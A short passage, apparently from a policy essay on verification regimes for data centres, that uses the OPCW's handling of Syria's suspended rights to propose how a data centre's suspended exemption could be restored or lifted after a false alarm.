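The exemption should also specify how a suspension ends. Syria originally had to complete every measure the Council demanded before it could regain its rights. In November 2025 the members let the Council decide whether to restore them, taking into account any progress. Syria has since begun destroying materials the OPCW identified, according to L'Orient Today's *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials* (2026). A data centre could regain its exemption once it has explained the missing records, corrected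 its declaration and passed several months of closer checks. If the alarm was false, the verifier should lift the suspension at once and compensate the operator, or honest operators will have another reason to keep inspectors out.
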